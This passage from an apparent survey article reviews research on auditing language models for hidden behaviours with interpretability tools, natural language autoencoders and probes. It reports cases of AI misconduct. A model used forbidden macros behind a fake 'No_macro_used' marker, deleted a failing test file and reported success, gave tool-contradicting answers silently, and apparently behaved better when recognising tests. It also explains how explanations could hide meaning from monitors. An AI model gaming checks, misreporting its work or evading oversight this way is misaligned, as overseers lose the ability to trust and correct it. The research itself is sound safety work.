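| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

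When a model explained itself truthfully, its explanation was more useful than any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, the gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly three to five points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit, including circuit tracing, which is meant to map the chain of features that leads to an output. The table compares each source of information separately, so it doesn't show the quantity in the formula, which is how much a tool adds for an investigator who also has the model's explanation.

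A simple program without access to the models' internal workings did almost as well as RelP, scoring 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It assumed only that each rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten decisions. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped nearly as much as the best white-box tool.

The gradient methods were better at finding which facts mattered than at recovering the whole rule. Without explanations, RelP raised the investigator's F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. F1 penalises both missing facts and wrongly named ones. But an investigator that knows price matters may still not know the price at which the decision changes. On rules with four facts, every AI investigator was right only 57% to 61% of the time.

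Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed. In the car models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. This accounted for about 56% of the variation for RelP but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact was involved, whether or not the model used it. Similarly, some of the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment highlighted a hospital tag in models that ignored it.

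An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. It tested 78 versions and gained only one or two points over RelP. Pando is an artificial test with small models, short rules and inputs that list every relevant fact, so a tool that succeeds on it may not work on a real model. Failure is more informative, because finding a model's real preferences should usually be harder than this test.

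### An investigator with a choice of tools

A real investigator would also choose what to ask and follow up on suspicious answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent do this with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes the supplied tests without solving the problem.

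The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any of them was right. They ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Its success rates included:

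| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In text completion, the model continues ordinary text instead of replying in a conversation. In another method, the model writes what the user might say next. The helper model produced up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. The same methods gave no benefit when the agent had to think of the prompts itself.

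The white-box tools helped with some models and not others. The researchers averaged the results of five such tools and compared them with chat alone:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against admitting it | Stronger training against admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 point of difference | −3.8 points |

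A researcher who tested only the models in the top left of this table would have concluded that white-box tools work. Those models were also the easiest to investigate, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. The hardest were the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Their average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

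How well text completion worked also depended on how the models had learned. With the helper, text completion uncovered 86.6% of behaviours in models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training. A model that has recently learned from thousands of documents about its own behaviour may produce similar documents when continuing a text. Nobody knows whether a real model with an undesirable tendency would have such documents to reproduce.

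A tool can also help much more with one behaviour than it does on average. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's output included features about AI governance and criticism of government systems. The agent then asked about policy, and the model's answers revealed its bias. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools that used a helper.

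Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. But when the model wrote messages as the user, the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's replies to people from different companies and found the favouritism.

### Why useful evidence can fail to help

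Some tools in AuditBench produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but didn't help the agent identify the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

One cause was that the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have used text completion, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved much of this problem by automatically trying many varied prompts.

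Noisy evidence also distracted the agent from better lines of enquiry. Petri tests models in elaborate scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for sabotage. With summaries of these tests, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of the runs it tested suspicions taken from the summaries. This helped it identify a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but its success with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Steering models towards honesty also distracted the agent, because they often admitted to faults they did not have.

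The third cause was that the agent struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that wrote code to satisfy the tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. These features were relevant to the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model was writing answers into its code. Petri's summaries directly described another model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent misread this as flattery.

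People can have the same difficulty. The clinicians who saw a heatmap highlight low bone density did not work out that the model was relying on age. In both cases, the output contained a clue to the fault, but the investigator still had to think of the fault that would explain it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

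Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. They took prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, looked for surprising responses, and used an AI agent to find out what caused them.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in a computer program. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, a value called "max", and then adds a value called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, usually treating "max" as the upper limit. The names caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed the two values "a" and "b".

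In a counterfactual experiment, an investigator edits one part of the input and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected 1,294 such edits for Gemma. They used edits that had changed how often a behaviour occurred by either at least 50 percentage points or no more than 15.

They then asked a second AI agent to predict whether each edit had made a difference. The agent always saw the original conversation and a description of the edit. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. It couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

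The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen edit that mattered as more likely to matter than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They tried three different models as the agent:

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With sparse autoencoder | With natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
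| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.654 |

No tool worked better than reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. Giving Opus more tool calls or letting it inspect more tokens did not improve its results. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night looking for better instructions and settings for each tool, without success. These results make it less likely that the tools failed only because the agent used them badly.

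The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of edits, depending on the tool and on whether the edit actually had an effect. In most of these cases, Opus switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. The changes corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think the tools succeeded in earlier cases because a planted secret often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as the idea of gold in a conversation that has nothing to do with gold. An investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. In the programming example, however, the cause was already visible in the prompt. Finding "max" and "min" in the activations wouldn't reveal that those names caused the error, because the model has to process them whether or not they cause it.

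The tools' outputs rarely included such a connection. Of 479 edits that had changed the model's behaviour, the researchers found only three whose prose descriptions included an explicit statement that one thing had caused the other. The logit lens had a similar problem in Pando, where it revealed the facts a model was processing but not which ones affected its decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues didn't test gradient attribution, the only type of white-box tool that reliably helped in Pando.

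Their test also differs from the situations where white-box tools would be most useful. Anyone who can edit a prompt and run the model again doesn't need a tool to predict the result. The tools matter more when no such check is available, such as when an investigator wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Their poor performance when the answer is known gives little reason to trust them when it isn't. But the researchers chose behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. The tools might be better at finding lasting preferences, which may come from the model's training.

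### Traces left by the planting

Preferences deliberately trained into a model may be a poor test of whether interpretability tools can find hidden behaviour, because the training itself can leave traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on random web text and calculated the average difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the trained model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training material, even in response to unrelated requests.

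An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A company's model that picked up a bad tendency during broad training might not have such an obvious trace, because Minder and colleagues could remove most of the trace by mixing ordinary text into the training material.

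Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how a behaviour is planted matters even among models that show it equally often. They made 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of models with these quirks.

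An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitation. The rate was about 11% when the researchers built the quirk into one of a model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a real tendency might arise. Contrary to Minder and colleagues' finding, mixing in unrelated material did not reliably make quirks harder to find. Of eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing reduced success in two, increased it in two and made little difference in four.

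Most of the successes in these two studies also relied on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. An investigator examining a company's newest model may have no such version, because the tendency could have developed gradually throughout training. Szablewski and colleagues tested only small models, so larger ones might give different results. Still, their findings suggest that a tool that finds planted tendencies may miss natural ones.

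### False alarms and human investigators

AuditBench measures how often an agent finds a hidden behaviour, but not how often it reports one that doesn't exist. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and making nine wrong guesses along with a right one doesn't lower the agent's score. A company that examined a harmless model this way would still receive ten guesses about what the model was hiding.

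*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests how often this happens. An AI auditor read samples of a model's responses and either described the model's hidden tendency or concluded that it had none. When the samples came from asking direct questions to an ordinary Llama 70B with nothing planted in it, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden tendency in only 8% of attempts. It usually claimed that the model was trying to maximise user engagement. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness when it audited unflawed stroke models.

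Human investigators have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that a small team could not reliably identify models that were concealing their abilities.

The experiments with AI agents don't show whether people would use the same tools better. A programmer who saw features about competition formats might have checked for code written only to pass the tests, which Claude Haiku didn't do. But people tend to accept plausible explanations of wrong answers, and a neat label on a feature could mislead them in the same way.

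## Reading a language model's internal states in plain language

Most white-box tools produce output that takes an expert to interpret, such as a list of features and their strengths. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which produces English prose instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how it works and how the researchers used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder for Gemma was one of the tools that failed to help AI agents predict the effects of prompt edits. However, Anthropic mainly uses the method to suggest why a model did something strange.

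### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to turn an input into a compact code and then rebuild the input from that code. Here the input is a single activation, meaning the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and the code is a piece of English text. The process has four steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers copy its activation *h* at one token, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
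2. The verbaliser, a copy of that model, receives *h* in its prompt at a place where a word would normally go. It writes an explanation *z* of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads *z* and produces its own list of numbers, *R*(*z*).
4. Training adjusts both copies so that *R*(*z*) gets closer to *h*.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the average squared distance between the two lists:

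*L* = E[‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²].

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

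FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²],

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied. A penalty for straying too far from the verbaliser's initial way of writing helped keep the text readable.

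In one test, Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The tool's explanation of the model's activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to those activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the new lines were garbled. The explanation had evidently captured something that affected the next line.

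### Why good reconstruction does not make an explanation true

The loss compares lists of numbers and never checks what the text means. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The idea of the proof is simple. Let π be a rule that swaps texts one for one, for instance by exchanging "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they appear. Change the verbaliser so that it writes π(*z*) instead of *z*, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes the swap before reading:

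*R*′(π(*z*)) = *R*(π⁻¹(π(*z*))) = *R*(*z*).

The reconstruction is identical, so the loss and the FVE don't change. But a person who takes the new text at face value will believe the opposite of what the old text meant.

The Claude autoencoders do not seem to have developed a private code of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly each time. These changes would have disrupted a code that depended on exact wording, but they might not have disrupted one that consistently swapped one meaning for another.

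An explanation in ordinary English can mislead even if it contains no coded message. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation in two parts. The first links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, the second could be false or missing and the reconstruction score would hardly change. Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies a state, but not whether it correctly describes what the state does.

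The explanations contain many false claims. One explanation of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims that gave a specific detail. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though reconstruction improved.

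Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Recurrence across neighbouring tokens was a better sign that a claim was true, so the researchers advise reading the explanations for recurring themes.

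All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. Investigators most want to know what the model is planning or suspecting, but claims about that can't be checked this way.

Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the explanations, using publicly released autoencoders for two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a generator wrote one short true account and several fluent rivals, each with one or two details changed. A language model then ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's explanation. Its gain was

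gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence).

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when the same judge read the conversation itself. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen across several methods. They conveyed a conversation's subject but lost most of the details that separate a true account from a plausible false one.

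### Three audits and their independent checks

Because a single explanation is unreliable, the best evidence for the method comes from cases where researchers could check its suggestions in another way.

In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Before a reply in Russian, the explanations repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker. These references began before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In each of five conversations that ended in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other.

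This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found examples of this kind. The search did not depend on the autoencoder, and it revealed a systematic fault that developers could fix.

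In another case, the researchers told Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a simple sum. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report tool results accurately. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

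The researchers checked this account of where 491 came from with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and the results supported it. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. Both answers influenced the model's reply, but the earlier one influenced it more.

This evidence supports a further conclusion about honesty less strongly. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That inference assumes that the explanations at earlier tokens were complete, which the graph did not test.

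The last case has the least independent support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task that the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway, and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about being graded, but explanations of its activations described the variable as a "compliance marker" and a trick, "possibly to cheat detection". Anthropic did not test whether this apparent reasoning affected what the model wrote.

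The system card also describes a case in which the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. A sparse autoencoder found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none related to a grader. Anthropic trusted the explanations and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but a second tool is not much of a check if researchers accept its results only when they agree with the first tool's.

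In a simpler and more direct test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the explanations of its internal states did mention it. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

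Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but not that the activation must be a belief about rewards. It could represent the task's instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output, and the edit would have the same effect. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

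A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers can spot this when the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without writing so. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down, but it declined. In some runs its reasoning never mentioned a test, yet a plain-language explanation of its internal states included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

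To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. If a grading model judged that any of the 50 referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. The paper and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, give these rates for Opus 4.6:

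| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai from users who had agreed to share them | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never mentioned being tested. The measured rate was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so they were probably false alarms.

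These percentages depend heavily on the rule of counting any one explanation out of 50. If a share *f* of explanations refer to a test, and they do so independently of each other, the share of transcripts that the rule flags is

1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰.

If *f* is 0.6%, this comes to 26%, so the SWE-bench figure could mean that only about one explanation in 170 mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the rates are useful for comparing sets of transcripts but do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

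Two other experiments supported the comparison. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. As Šekrst and Geld point out, these changes would also affect a state that represented artificial wording or the format of an exam question. There is good evidence that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the model has concluded it is being tested.

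The method can also find less awareness than the model expresses in its own writing, as it did on the blackmail test. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the activation just before each reply instead of sampling tokens. It found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of replies in its automated safety tests, mostly where the model didn't mention this in writing, and in about 0.3% of replies in internal coding sessions. The explanations agreed only weakly with a separate measure of awareness, based on the average difference between activations on prompts that did and did not mention a test. Suppressing similar internal patterns in an early version of the model moderately increased its misbehaviour,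 mostly by making it more willing to help with misuse. This gives some reason to think that awareness of a test makes a model look safer, regardless of which tool measures that awareness best.

### Success in an audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

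Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an agent, investigated the model. To succeed, it had to find more than the model's odd habits; it had to discover that the model had learned that these habits exploited documented biases. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

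This is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the odd habits to their common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. But when the agent could search the data from every stage, it tended to look in the wrong part, and the autoencoder helped.

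Success also depended on which layer the researchers read, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have to guess. They chose a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the usual choice, revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

### What activations contain that answers leave out

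A model's activations may contain information that it doesn't, or can't, put in its answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model. They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they worded each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. It had apparently picked up clues that it could not use when asked directly.

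Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an investigator with access to a more capable model could get the same information without looking inside the weaker one. Nobody can do this for the most capable model available, because there is no stronger model to use.

A cheaper way to get at such information is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

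*P*(label | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a correctness probe, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, label each response right or wrong, and fit *w* and *b* to predict the label. The probe answers only that one question, but it is much cheaper to run than a second language model that writes hundreds of tokens about each activation.

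The internal scores in *Inside-Out*, which ranked answers better than the models' outputs did, came from a probe of this kind. Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, probed models after they had read a question but before they wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia questions could predict whether the model would answer correctly, including on other sets of factual questions, but it did poorly on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

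A correctness probe is trained on labels that come from the right answers, so it is much like a model's track record on different groups of cases. Both may be unreliable for new kinds of question, as the probe's failure on mathematics shows. Neither of these studies tested whether people catch more errors when they see the probe's score.

Denamganaï compared how well a linear probe and the natural language autoencoder reveal whether a hint caused a model's answer. Two models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï reran those prompts without the hint to check its effect. For both models, the probe could predict from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The autoencoder's explanations never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them could infer little about its effect.

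Bazzani and Mossing found something similar. They gave Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. Longer training did not make explanations of the activation at that last square any better at revealing whether the square had misled Qwen, and neither did several improvements to the method. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe makes this less likely, at least for the two models it worked on. The activations seem to contain the information, but the verbaliser leaves it out, perhaps because it helps little in rebuilding the activation.

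Training for longer does not necessarily solve this. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved early on, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving, including how often the explanations named a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Near the end of training, the researchers briefly rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

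### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer, so reviewers may still need tools that read its internal states. Researchers usually test whether this written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the prompt and, if the answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

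Šekrst and Geld describe other experiments, from 2023, in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, likewise note that reasoning models often reach the right answer internally before they finish writing the steps. The later steps may be a sound argument for the answer, but in those cases they didn't produce it, so a reviewer who checks them isn't checking how the model reached it.

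Such an argument can still expose a wrong answer, as the success of written explanations on LSAT questions suggests. Omissions matter more when a reviewer wants to know why a model acted as it did. In the case of the deleted test file, Mythos Preview argued in its written reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying it. A reviewer could reject that argument without any special tool, but the reasoning gave no sign that the model might have been thinking about how a grader would react.

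Training doesn't reward honesty in either the autoencoder's text or the model's written reasoning. It rewards reasoning that leads to good answers and verbaliser text that leads to good reconstructions. Denamganaï also points out that the verbaliser is a separate model that writes afterwards, so its text never influences what the original model does, whereas written reasoning can.

Šekrst and Geld compare both kinds of text with people's accounts of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices, but an investigator reading a language model's activations usually has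 no such record.

### Should oversight rely on these tools?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers would eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors use a brain scan, and find tendencies to deceive or seek power as well as more ordinary flaws. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei presented this as a race, because models might become extremely powerful before anyone could examine them this way.

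Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda mainly objected that the tools are imperfect and that nobody can tell how much they miss. Failing to find signs of deception would therefore not show that a model was honest, although finding them would be informative. Nanda did not think studying behaviour alone would be reliable either, since a capable model might behave well only when watched. Nanda recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

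Later in 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try simple methods such as prompting and probes before complicated ones. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers were making real progress towards fully understanding how networks compute.

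Natural language autoencoders are closer to the pragmatic approach. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box and could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. They justify the tool by its usefulness in audits. It has had successes there, but a success rate of 12% to 15% on a planted motive is well below the reliable detection that Amodei wanted. The blackmail test also supports Nanda's worry about negative results, because the tool missed suspicions that the model had written down.

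Computation also limits the verbaliser's use. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one explanation could cover a longer passage. This made invented facts easier to find when the invention filled the passage, but it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one token. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for therefore can't know how many activations to average.

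Anthropic recommends treating the explanations as a source of hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this is sound advice for ordinary behaviour, such as replies in the wrong language, where researchers can search the training data or change the prompt. But for a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion in a real model, there may be no independent way to check. They fear that regulators who have heard that the tool reveals a model's thoughts will accept its text as reliable evidence, or treat the absence of worrying text as proof that nothing is wrong.

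Even as a source of hypotheses, the tool may add less than its best-known cases suggest. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also helped develop natural language autoencoders, re-examined four of the published case studies, including the language switching and the ignored tool result. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool can still help an investigator choose which of several plausible guesses to pursue first, since persistent references to Russian, for example, are a reason to start with one of them. But a fair test should compare the tool with a capable model reasoning from the description alone.
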